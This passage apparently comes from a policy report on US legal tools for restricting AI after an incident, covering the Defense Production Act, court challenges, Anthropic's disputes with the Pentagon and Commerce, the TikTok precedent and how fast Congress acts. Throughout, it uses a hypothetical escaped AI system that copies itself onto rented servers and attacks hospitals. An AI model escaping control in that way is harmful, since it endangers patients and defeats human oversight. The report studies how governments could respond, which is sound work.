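Rozenshtein argued the next day that the threat's legality depended on what Hegseth was demanding. If the Pentagon only wanted priority over other customers for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, its authority was well established, but Anthropic wasn't disputing that authority.

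The more likely demand was for the same model without the limits in Anthropic's contract. The government could argue this was an existing product on different terms, since the weights and abilities would be identical. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of the service and that it sold no unrestricted version to anyone. The regulations partly supported Anthropic, because a company can normally reject a rated order from a buyer that won't accept its regular terms of sale. But the government could use its allocation power instead, and Rozenshtein thought the broad wording of that power arguably favoured the government.

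Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be much harder to justify, since a retrained model looks like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, has argued that the Act doesn't clearly require companies to make things they don't ordinarily supply, though some agencies disagree. The government could also point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology.

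Rozenshtein compared this demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one of these requests, saying that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The Pentagon would have a firmer legal basis under the DPA than the FBI had, because the FBI was relying on a general law about court orders. But Anthropic could argue that retraining would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to express values it rejects.

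The same distinctions would matter after an AI incident. The government would have a strong case for giving hospital defenders first access to a model that was already on sale. It could also ask for a version with fewer safeguards if the developer already supplied one, as Anthropic later did with Mythos 5. An order to invent a tool to find escaped copies would raise the same problem as forced retraining.

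An order to withdraw a model would avoid the argument about new products, because the company wouldn't have to make anything. But the order would supply nothing to the government, so it would be harder to defend as an allocation. Withdrawing a model to free its servers for defenders would fit the Act much better than withdrawing it because its answers were dangerous.

Rozenshtein pointed out that Hegseth didn't have to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. Anthropic still refused, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk. The designation was hard to reconcile with the DPA threat, which implied that the military couldn't do without the company's technology.

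### An Act with an expiry date

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts at least 53 renewals of the DPA's temporary powers since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years. The longer lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991 and covered the whole Gulf War. Congress then backdated the renewal to October 1990.

The more recent lapse began when the DPA expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. The law that ended the shutdown 42 days later renewed the DPA only until 30 January 2026. In December 2025 Congress extended it to 30 September 2026 through the annual defence authorisation act.

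The next extension was even shorter. Congress put it in a stopgap funding law, which the Senate passed 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026). Trump signed the law on 2 September. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" in the DPA's expiry clause.

Congress hadn't passed another stopgap by 30 November, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). Senators expected one that would fund the government until February or March. The stopgap would extend the DPA only if Congress included a separate clause to do so.

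If an AI incident happened during a lapse, agencies couldn't issue new rated contracts or add priority ratings to existing ones. Contracts that already had ratings would continue. Haynes Boone thinks agencies could arguably also place new rated orders under umbrella contracts signed before the lapse. The government could prepare by signing a rated umbrella contract for cloud computing now and placing orders under it as needed.

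Under section 705, the power to obtain information lasts for two years after the rest of the Act ends, but the expiry clause doesn't list that power among its exceptions. A developer that received a subpoena during a lapse could therefore argue that the power had expired.

Four sections do remain in force:

- Section 104 stops the President from using the Act to control wages or prices without approval from Congress.
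- Section 707 is the liability shield.
- Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements for the national defence, with some protection from antitrust law.
- Section 721 lets the government review foreign takeovers of American companies and block those that threaten national security.

A separate law also preserves the power to allocate materials and services to increase domestic energy supplies. None of these provisions could stop a training run. But section 708 could help competing AI companies agree on how to cut off an escaped system, and section 707 would still protect a company that had obeyed an earlier order.

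### What H.R. 7688 would change

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, H.R. 7688, would extend the main powers to 30 September 2031 but make some of them harder to use. The President can currently issue priority and allocation orders that are "necessary or appropriate" for the national defence, and the bill would delete "or appropriate". The President could probably still lawfully take chips for defenders during an attack, but might not be able to reserve them in case of a second attack.

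The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would let the President control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Such controls would last at most a year, with one extension of up to 180 days. The Congressional Research Service describes the emergency condition as applying to all priority and allocation orders, but in the bill it applies only to control of the civilian market. On that reading, an agency could still demand computing from one cloud company without a declared emergency.

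The bill would remove "or appropriate" from section 705 as well, which would strengthen the objection to a broad reporting rule like Biden's. It would also raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000 and require companies to bring any lawsuit over a DPA action directly in the federal appeals court in Washington.

Other changes in the bill could better prepare the government for an AI incident. A new subcommittee would study how AI and other emerging technologies affect the national defence. The bill would also revive a reserve of outside experts who could work temporarily for the Commerce, Defense and Homeland Security Departments in an emergency. The experts would help officials judge technical warnings quickly, but the government would have almost a year to write the final rules for the reserve, and the departments would then have 180 days to set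 up their units.

The bill wouldn't expand the priority and allocation powers to let the government halt an AI system for being dangerous. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but nobody had introduced a matching Senate bill by mid-August.

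## How fast courts stop an emergency measure

A judge can suspend an emergency order within hours of a lawsuit, but courts have often left such orders in force for months or years. The delay depends on who sues, whether the court will act before deciding the whole case, and whether a higher court pauses the ruling. A lawsuit may hardly affect an AI restriction that officials need for only two weeks, but it matters much more for one that has to last a year.

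### Who can sue

Federal courts hear a case only if the person suing has standing, which means showing a definite harm that the order caused and that a ruling would probably remedy. A company ordered to withdraw its product can easily show all of this.

Customers have more difficulty suing, because the order applies to the company and harms them only through the company's response. The Supreme Court has accepted such claims when the response was predictable. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), it let fuel producers challenge emissions rules for cars, because rules that push carmakers towards electric vehicles will obviously reduce fuel sales. A business that lost access to an AI model because the developer obeyed an export control letter could make the same argument.

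Informal pressure is much harder to challenge. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users alleged that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court held that they lacked standing, partly because the platforms had often removed such posts on their own judgement. If a developer withdrew a model after a phone call from the White House, customers who sued would have to prove that the call caused the withdrawal.

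### Preliminary injunctions and stays

A full lawsuit can take years, so challengers often ask for a preliminary injunction, which suspends a measure while the case continues. Under *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a challenger must show that it will probably win and will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Courts treat the last two as one question when the government is the opponent.

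Suppose officials order a cloud company to stop renting out AI chips while they search for an escaped system, and the company loses $2 million a day. Lost money doesn't normally count as irreparable harm, because the losing side can repay it later. But the federal government is generally immune from claims for this kind of loss, so a court may well treat it as irreparable. Even if the company had a good legal argument, a judge could still deny an injunction for fear that new rentals would help the system spread.

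A challenger's chances of getting an injunction also depend on the court. The federal appeals court that covers California, where several of the largest AI developers are based, allows an injunction on a weaker legal argument if the balance of hardships tips sharply in the challenger's favor. A challenger who needs faster relief can ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant the same day. The order normally lasts no more than 14 days and can be extended once. The steel companies asked for one after Truman seized their mills in 1952, and a judge refused it the next day.

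When the government loses, it can ask for a stay, which pauses the ruling and keeps the measure in force during the appeal. The steel companies won an injunction on 29 April 1952, and an appeals court stayed it a day later. President Trump's tariffs under IEEPA remained in force much longer after the government first lost. The Court of International Trade ruled against them on 28 May 2025, but, as the Congressional Research Service explains, stays kept them in effect until the Supreme Court's decision in February 2026.

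The government collected more than $200 billion from the tariffs before they ended, according to The Regulatory Review, and was still working out the refunds months later. The worldwide tariffs lasted 324 days, 268 of them after a court had found them unlawful. The government can refund a tariff, but it can't give a developer back the months its best model was offline.

### What Trump v. CASA changed

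Until 2025, a single judge could block a federal policy for everyone in the country, even if only one person had sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), a case about President Trump's order on birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that such universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress gave the courts. A judge can still give complete relief to the people who sued, but shouldn't go further just to protect others.

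If the government ordered 200 cloud companies to drop unidentified customers, and one company sued and won, the other 199 would still have to obey. But the exempt company would be an obvious place for an escaped AI system to rent servers.

*CASA* left several ways to get wider relief. One cloud company could sue on behalf of all 200 in a class action. Opponents of the citizenship order tried this at once, and 13 days after *CASA* a judge in New Hampshire blocked the order for a nationwide class of children. A state can sue too, and complete relief for a state may require a broad injunction. The Court didn't decide whether judges can set aside an agency's rule for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act, a remedy called vacatur.

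Courts probably can't vacate export controls, because Congress exempted them from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. *CASA*, which limits injunctions to protecting the parties who sued, therefore helps the government most when it uses export control rules to restrict many companies at once. The ruling makes little difference to a letter like the one Anthropic received in June, because an injunction protecting the only recipient would suspend the whole measure.

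### From order to outcome

The table counts the days from each order. The tariff count starts on 2 April 2025, the date of the worldwide tariffs, and the count for the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk starts on 3 March 2026, the date of the formal decisions.

| Measure | First adverse ruling | Loss of effect | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, 1952 | 21 days | 55 days | Struck down after 55 days |
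| Tornado Cash designation, 2022 | 841 days | 956 days, when the Treasury lifted it | Ruled unlawful after about 990 days |
| Worldwide IEEPA tariffs, 2025 | 56 days | 324 days | Struck down after 324 days |
| Anthropic designation under the older law, 2026 | 23 days | 23 days | Trial court set it aside after 177 days |
| Anthropic designation under the 2018 law, 2026 | None | Still in effect | Upheld after 206 days; rehearing request pending |
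| Export control order on Anthropic's models, 2026 | None | 18 days, when Commerce withdrew it | No known ruling on its legality |

The Tornado Cash case took longest partly because the users sought a final judgment and lost in the first court, so the first ruling against the government came from an appeals court. The steel case moved quickly because the Supreme Court took it before the appeals court had ruled on the merits. The Court could do the same with an AI order, but it rarely takes cases that early.

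No court stopped any of these measures in its first two weeks. The earliest adverse ruling in the table came after 21 days, by which time the escaped system in the earlier example would have added 21 copies at a rate of one a day. An order that could work within two weeks would therefore probably have done so before a court ruled against it, whether or not it was lawful.

### The two designations of Anthropic

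The Pentagon used two statutes against Anthropic, and the company had to challenge them in different courts. Section 3252 of Title 10, which dates from 2010, lets the Defense Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, an excluded company can go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

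On 26 February Anthropic publicly refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designations followed on 3 March.

Litigation narrowed the measures before any judge had ruled. Government lawyers conceded that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Hegseth had announced a much broader restriction.

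### The California ruling

On 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the President's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency stay, so the injunction remained in force. The government may have seen little need for a stay, since the injunction left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier and the other designation still applied.

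Lin made her decision final on 27 August in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government could then defend itself by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

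Much of the evidence came from the officials' own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and the Pentagon's four-page risk memorandum complained of Anthropic's increasingly hostile conduct in the press. The memorandum's author, Emil Michael, emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin pointed out that the military had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years and given the company a top-secret clearance.

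She also found that the designation went beyond the statute. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and Anthropic's unrebutted evidence showed that it couldn't alter or switch off a model once the military had deployed it. The section did not let Hegseth ban contractors from unrelated business with the company. The Pentagon had also not explained, as Congress required, which less intrusive measures it had considered, and the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand.

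Anthropic lost one claim, that the President had no constitutional power to tell agencies to stop using its products. Lin set the designation aside and added a permanent injunction, because setting it aside wouldn't by itself have stopped agencies from following the President's directive again. She refused to pause the injunction for even a week, noting that the government had complied with an earlier injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

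Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason for the military to choose a different supplier, which Lin's order allowed, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude in its civilian business.

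### The appeals court in Washington

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit had already refused Anthropic's request to suspend the designation under the 2018 law during the case (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The three judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and didn't try to answer them. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable financial harm, but decided that the military's need to choose its AI suppliers during an armed conflict mattered more.

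Anthropic's efforts to reassure its customers counted against it in court. Its chief executive had said that the designation wouldn't affect the vast majority of them, and the judges quoted this when they assessed the company's losses. A company in this position needs to reassure investors while also convincing a court that the measure will harm it.

The same judges heard the full case in May. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier could be enough to show a risk, while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson was highly critical of Hegseth (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On 25 September they ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that the statute covers, and Henderson dissented (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic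 Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)).

The two laws' different wording helps explain the conflicting results. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product, so the Pentagon didn't have to call Anthropic an adversary. CCIA, a tech industry association, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling left contractors unsure what might count as a risk. Frazier (2026) criticised the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat.

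On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the legally required notice and chance to respond (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive.

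The Pentagon cited two statutes to keep Anthropic out of its systems, and one of them worked. Officials restricting an AI system after an incident could also rely on two laws at once, such as IEEPA and export control law, so that a challenger would have to defeat both.

### Legion's lawsuit

The only known lawsuit against the June export control order came from an Anthropic customer. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting software for lawyers, sued in Washington on 23 June, 11 days after the order. It had built its product on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada, so the order would have cut off some of its staff even if Anthropic had kept Fable 5 running for Americans.

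Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that AI was advancing so quickly that the company could never catch up (The Next Web).

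That is a plausible account of irreparable harm, but the government could have replied that Legion could use Anthropic's other models or a competitor's. The exemption for export controls was also an obstacle to the claim under the Administrative Procedure Act. Even if Legion had won, a judge might, after *CASA*, only have stopped the government from punishing Anthropic for serving Legion, leaving millions of other users without the model.

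The Commerce Department withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. Courts normally dismiss a case as moot once there is nothing left to stop. They make an exception when the defendant could easily start again, and in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) the Supreme Court used it to let a man continue his lawsuit after the government had taken him off the No Fly List. Legion could have relied on that case, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls. But no court is publicly known to have ruled on Legion's claims, so the next company to receive such a letter will have no precedent on them to cite.

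### Why a company may comply without suing

The June order was addressed to Anthropic, so Anthropic was better placed than Legion to challenge it. Anthropic chose to negotiate instead, though it was already suing the government in two courts.

The simplest explanation for why Anthropic didn't sue over the export order is that negotiating was faster. In March it had taken Anthropic 17 days to win an injunction. If it had sued on Monday 15 June and moved at the same pace, it would have won on 2 July, a day after it put Fable back online. It could also have lost, and the government could have asked for a stay of any injunction.

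Suing doesn't suspend an order, so Anthropic would have had to keep its models offline or risk criminal penalties while it waited for a ruling. It also needed the Commerce Department's goodwill, because the same officials would decide on any licence and could restrict its next model. While Legion was suing, Anthropic said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter (Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*).

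The government also demanded different things of the company in the two disputes. The Pentagon wanted it to give up limits the company considered essential to its purpose, whereas a better filter could address the Commerce Department's concern. A company is more likely to sue when it can't accept the government's conditions for lifting an order. Smaller developers might not sue even then, because a few weeks without their main product could bankrupt them before a judge ruled.

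After a real AI escape, there might be even fewer challengers. The AI system has no legal standing, and a cloud company ordered to drop one dangerous customer would lose little money. The most likely challengers would be developers whose models the government had withdrawn and people who wanted to publish model weights.

### First Amendment challenges

Someone who wants to publish weights could argue that a ban restricts speech, whether it comes from an emergency order or a new law.

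The closest precedents come from disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government said he needed an export licence. In 1999, more than four years after he sued, a federal appeals court in California ruled that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint (a restriction imposed before publication). It reasoned that programmers use source code to exchange ideas. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in 2000, before the rehearing, so the opinion never became binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

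Code that counts as protected speech can still be restricted because of what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court treated the program as speech but thought the ban targeted its function, not its message. Such a ban must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court used a similar test for the TikTok law in 2025.

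Model weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than Bernstein's program, because people don't read weights to learn what their author thinks. A developer could reply that other researchers study weights to understand how a model works. Even if a court accepted this, the government would probably have a good case for restricting weights that anyone could use as a powerful hacking tool, but a much weaker one for banning a paper that explained how to train the model.

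A developer might also lose the early stages of a lawsuit, when speed matters most. In 2015 Defense Distributed, a company that published computer files for 3D-printing guns, challenged an export control that had made it take them down. An appeals court refused a preliminary injunction in 2016 without deciding whether the control violated the First Amendment. It reasoned that wrongly granting an injunction could permanently harm national security, because nobody could recall the files, while wrongly refusing one would harm the company only temporarily. The same reasoning applies almost exactly to dangerous model weights.

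Restrictions on a hosted model raise the separate question of whether its answers are speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Users might have a better argument, because the First Amendment also protects a right to receive information. But an order withdrawing a model because it could hack into hospitals would target what the model did, so the government could again rely on *Corley*.

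A statute could make these challenges harder to win by adding safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state could require exhibitors to submit films to a censor only if the censor decided quickly and, to ban a film, went to court itself and got a prompt ruling. If a court applied that standard to AI models, an open-ended export control letter with no hearing would probably fail. A law that let officials suspend a model for a few days and then made them justify the suspension to a judge would be much more likely to pass.

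Retaliation is the easiest First Amendment claim for an AI company to bring, because the court doesn't have to decide whether code, weights or a model's answers are speech. Anthropic won in California with a claim based on its own public statements. A statute would not protect officials from such a claim if they used it to punish a critic, but they would face much less risk if they restricted every model that failed the same published test.

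## How fast Congress acts and whether its restrictions last

Congress has passed major laws within three weeks of a shock, but usually when the President asked for them. Laws that restrict an industry have taken much longer, and a President may then decline to enforce them. The closest comparison of the two routes is the case of the video app TikTok, which President Trump tried to ban by emergency order in 2020 and Congress restricted by statute in 2024.

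### The 2020 orders against TikTok and WeChat

In 2020 the Chinese company ByteDance owned TikTok, and another Chinese company, Tencent, owned the messaging app WeChat. American officials feared that the Chinese government could use both apps to collect data on Americans and influence what they saw. On 6 August Trump issued an order against each app under IEEPA, relying on the emergency he had declared in 2019 over foreign technology. The orders prohibited transactions with the two companies after 45 days and left the Commerce Department to decide which transactions they covered.

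The department published its lists on 18 September. App stores would have to drop both apps within days. From 12 November, American companies would also have to stop hosting TikTok's data and carrying its traffic, which would have made the app almost unusable.

WeChat users sued in California, and Judge Laurel Beeler suspended the WeChat ban on 19 September, a day before it was due to start. Many Chinese Americans had no other practical way to talk to relatives in China, so she found serious questions about whether the ban violated the First Amendment. The government had plenty of evidence about the general threat from China, but very little that banning WeChat for everyone would reduce it. The government could have kept the app off its own devices instead.

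On 27 September, a few hours before app stores had to drop TikTok, Judge Carl Nichols in Washington suspended that part of the ban too. He thought the government had probably exceeded its powers under IEEPA, which exempts personal communications and, under the Berman Amendment, informational materials such as videos. On 30 October a judge in Pennsylvania relied on the same amendment to block the November restrictions, in a case brought by three people who earned money from their TikTok videos.

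President Biden revoked both orders on 9 June 2021, 307 days after Trump issued them. Neither ban had taken effect, partly because the 45-day delay gave the challengers time to go to court first. An emergency AI order would probably take effect immediately, as the June 2026 export control order did.

On 14 August 2020 Trump also used a different statute, section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which covers foreign takeovers. He ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business within 90 days. No court blocked the order, but the government let the deadline pass and kept negotiating with the company for years.

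### The 2024 statute

In March 2024 a bipartisan group in the House introduced a bill that named ByteDance and TikTok. The House passed it eight days later by 352 votes to 65, but the Senate didn't take it up. House leaders then revised the bill to give ByteDance more time to sell TikTok and put it in a package with military aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. The House approved the part containing the TikTok measure by 360 to 58 on 20 April, and the Senate passed the whole package by 79 to 18 three days later. Biden signed it on 24 April, 50 days after the original bill was introduced. The Senate never voted on TikTok alone, so some of the 79 may have been voting mainly for the aid.

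The Act gave ByteDance 270 days to sell. After that, app stores and hosting companies that kept serving TikTok would face fines of up to $5,000 for each American user. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the fines could in theory have reached $850 billion.

Congress planned for a lawsuit by sending any challenge straight to the D.C. Circuit, avoiding a repeat of the conflicting trial court rulings of 2020. TikTok sued in May and lost there in December. On 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech but accepted that preventing China from collecting data on so many Americans was important enough to justify it. They deferred to the government's predictions about what China might do, but did not rely on the classified evidence the government offered.

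### A year without enforcement

TikTok went offline on the evening of 18 January and came back the next day, after Trump promised that the companies serving it would not be punished. On 20 January, hours after taking office, he told the Attorney General not to enforce the law for 75 days. He issued four more such orders that year.

The Act allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if the President certified that there were binding agreements for a sale. Trump never certified this. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores for almost four weeks because a President's promise not to enforce a law doesn't repeal it. They restored the app after Attorney General Pam Bondi assured them in writing that they would face no penalties.

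On 22 January 2026, 368 days after the deadline, ByteDance completed a deal that moved TikTok's American business into a joint venture. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent of the venture, just below the 20 percent stake at which the Act treats an app as foreign-controlled.

TikTok couldn't challenge the statute with the argument it had used against the emergency orders in 2020, because the Berman Amendment limits what a President can do under IEEPA but doesn't stop Congress from passing a different law. The statute also remained in force while Trump declined to apply it, and ByteDance still had a reason to sell. But for a year the restriction depended on the President almost as much as an executive order would have.

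An AI law could also go unenforced if the restricted model was popular. Trump credited TikTok with helping him win young voters, and millions of people would object to losing a chatbot they used every day. A President would have much less reason to protect an escaped system that was attacking hospitals.

TikTok was not an emergency, so its history is weak evidence of how fast Congress would act in one. Congress passed the law 1,357 days after Trump's first order, and officials never alleged that the app was causing harm that grew by the hour. The law also had a foreign target, and courts would probably defer less to Congress if it shut down an American developer's model because of what the model could say or do.

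### Congress after a shock

After real shocks, Congress has moved much faster. The table counts the days from each event to the President's signature.

| Law | Event | Days | Final votes | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation for Use of Military Force, 2001 | Attacks of 11 September | 7 | House 420–1, Senate 98–0 | None |
| USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | Attacks of 11 September | 45 | House 357–66, Senate 98–1 | Some surveillance powers after four years |
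| Bank rescue, 2008 | Collapse of Lehman Brothers, 15 September | 18 | House 263–171, Senate 74–25 | Power to buy assets after about 15 months, extendable to two years |
| CARES Act, 2020 | National emergency over COVID-19, 13 March | 14 | House voice vote, Senate 96–0 | Most relief within months |

The starting date matters for the last of these. Health officials announced the first confirmed American case of COVID-19 on 21 January 2020, 66 days before President Trump signed the CARES Act. An AI escape could be similarly hard to date. Officials might learn of it weeks after it happened, and members of Congress might not treat it as a crisis until it did visible damage.

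Even the fastest law in the table would be slow compared with an executive order. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models a day after Amazon's warning.

### Why those laws passed quickly

Officials had usually done some of the drafting, or at least the thinking, before the crisis. The Justice Department had wanted several of the PATRIOT Act's wiretapping powers since the 1990s, and it sent Congress a proposal about a week after the September 11 attacks. In April 2008, five months before Lehman failed, Treasury officials wrote a contingency plan called "Break the Glass" for buying troubled assets from banks. The bill Treasury sent Congress that September was only three pages long. The CARES Act was much longer, but it paid out a lot of its money through existing loan and unemployment programmes.

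The force authorisation needed little preparation because its main clause was only 60 words long. The White House had proposed a wider power to prevent any future terrorism or aggression. Congress instead limited the authorisation to those responsible for the attacks and anyone who harboured them. An AI law could be almost as short if it only let an official suspend a system for 30 days.

Party leaders also agreed that a law was needed, although their agreement wasn't always enough to pass it. In 2008 the leaders of both parties supported the bank rescue, but the House rejected it on 29 September by 228 votes to 205. The Dow Jones share index fell 7 percent that day. Four days later the House passed a revised version that added unrelated tax breaks and more protection for bank deposits.

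The President wanted all four laws, which may be the main reason they were enacted quickly. A President who opposes a bill can take ten days, not counting Sundays, to veto it, and none of the four faced that delay.

Expiry dates made some of the laws easier to support. Several members of Congress who disliked the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers accepted them because 16 provisions would end in 2005 unless Congress renewed them. Congress made 14 of those permanent in 2006. It repeatedly extended the other two, along with a later power, but all three lapsed in March 2020 when it couldn't agree on another renewal. The force authorisation had no expiry date, and Presidents of both parties relied on it for more than 20 years, including against the Islamic State, a group that didn't exist under that name in 2001.

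A short expiry date can also push the executive back towards legally doubtful powers. The CARES Act banned evictions from many homes with federal support, but only for 120 days. When Congress didn't extend the ban, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention imposed a broader one in September 2020 under an old public health law. Congress later extended that ban by a month, and the agency then kept renewing it alone. The Supreme Court blocked the agency's ban in August 2021 because the old law didn't authorise it. By then it had lasted almost a year, about three times as long as Congress's original ban.

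### Restricting an industry

All four crisis laws mainly gave the executive money or power. Congress has been much slower to impose new duties on companies. After Lehman's collapse, it passed the bank rescue in 18 days but took 674 days to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened bank regulation. After the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, Congress took 240 days to pass new accounting rules, and it finished them only after a second scandal, at the telecommunications company WorldCom.

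The FAA used its existing power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the aircraft's second crash, but Congress took 658 days to change the law on certifying aircraft, and did so as part of a much larger spending bill.

A law about AI could follow either pattern. Congress might quickly pass a law letting an official switch off a dangerous system, because such a law would resemble the force authorisation. It would probably need many months to agree on testing rules, liability and licences for the whole industry. Companies have more time to lobby over a long bill, and each section gives someone a reason to vote against it.

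Congress can also approve an order after the President has issued it. On 6 March 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country to stop panicked customers from withdrawing their money. He cited the Trading with the Enemy Act, a wartime law and IEEPA's predecessor, although the country was at peace. Congress met on 9 March and passed a law confirming his action the same day. The House debated it for about 40 minutes, and most members had not seen a copy.

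A President could do the same after an AI incident by issuing an order under the nearest available statute and asking Congress to confirm it within days. Courts have generally let Congress retroactively approve executive actions that it could have authorised in advance. But Congress couldn't use such a law to make past conduct a crime, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. A President confident in the original order also might never ask for approval.

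### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, the bill to give BIS power over remote access, shows how slowly even a popular technology bill can move without a crisis. The House passed an earlier version by voice vote on 9 September 2024, according to Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 8152*. The Senate referred it to the Banking Committee, and it died when that Congress ended.

Supporters tried again in April 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the new bill 51–0, and Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows no speech against it in the floor debate on 12 January. The House passed it that day by 369 votes to 22, a larger majority than the TikTok law received. The Senate again sent it to the Banking Committee, where a matching bill by two Republicans and two Democrats had been waiting since December. In late June the House bill was still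 there, and the advocacy group FDD Action was still urging Congress to pass it (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

Part of the difficulty is that the bill could affect many companies. Wise, a trade lawyer at Crowell & Moring, warned that it could significantly disrupt cloud companies, which have assumed for nearly 20 years that renting out computing isn't an export. The two chambers' texts also differ in ways that matter for AI. The House version covers any "foreign person" and any item under American export jurisdiction. The Commerce Secretary would have to tell two congressional committees about planned rules but wouldn't need their approval.

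The Senate version is much narrower. It covers only rented computing infrastructure, and only customers linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The institute thinks this leaves a gap, since a Chinese company could train a model on a managed platform instead of renting bare machines, and it recommends covering such platforms too.

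The House version also appears to cover finished software that people use online, which would give BIS clear authority over access to American AI models. BIS could then require a licence before a user in Berlin sent a prompt to Fable, if the model counted as a controlled item and the Secretary had found a serious risk. The Senate version would not allow this. Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor of the House bill, told the House that it applied only to people from a few hostile countries, but the text he was voting on contains no such limit. A company might cite his statement in court, though judges would give far more weight to the text.

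Parts of the bill may soon become law through the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year to set defence policy. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe the Act as one of the few bills that Congress treats as essential, and count nearly two dozen provisions on AI in the previous year's version. Members are reluctant to vote against it, so supporters of stalled bills try to attach their bills to it.

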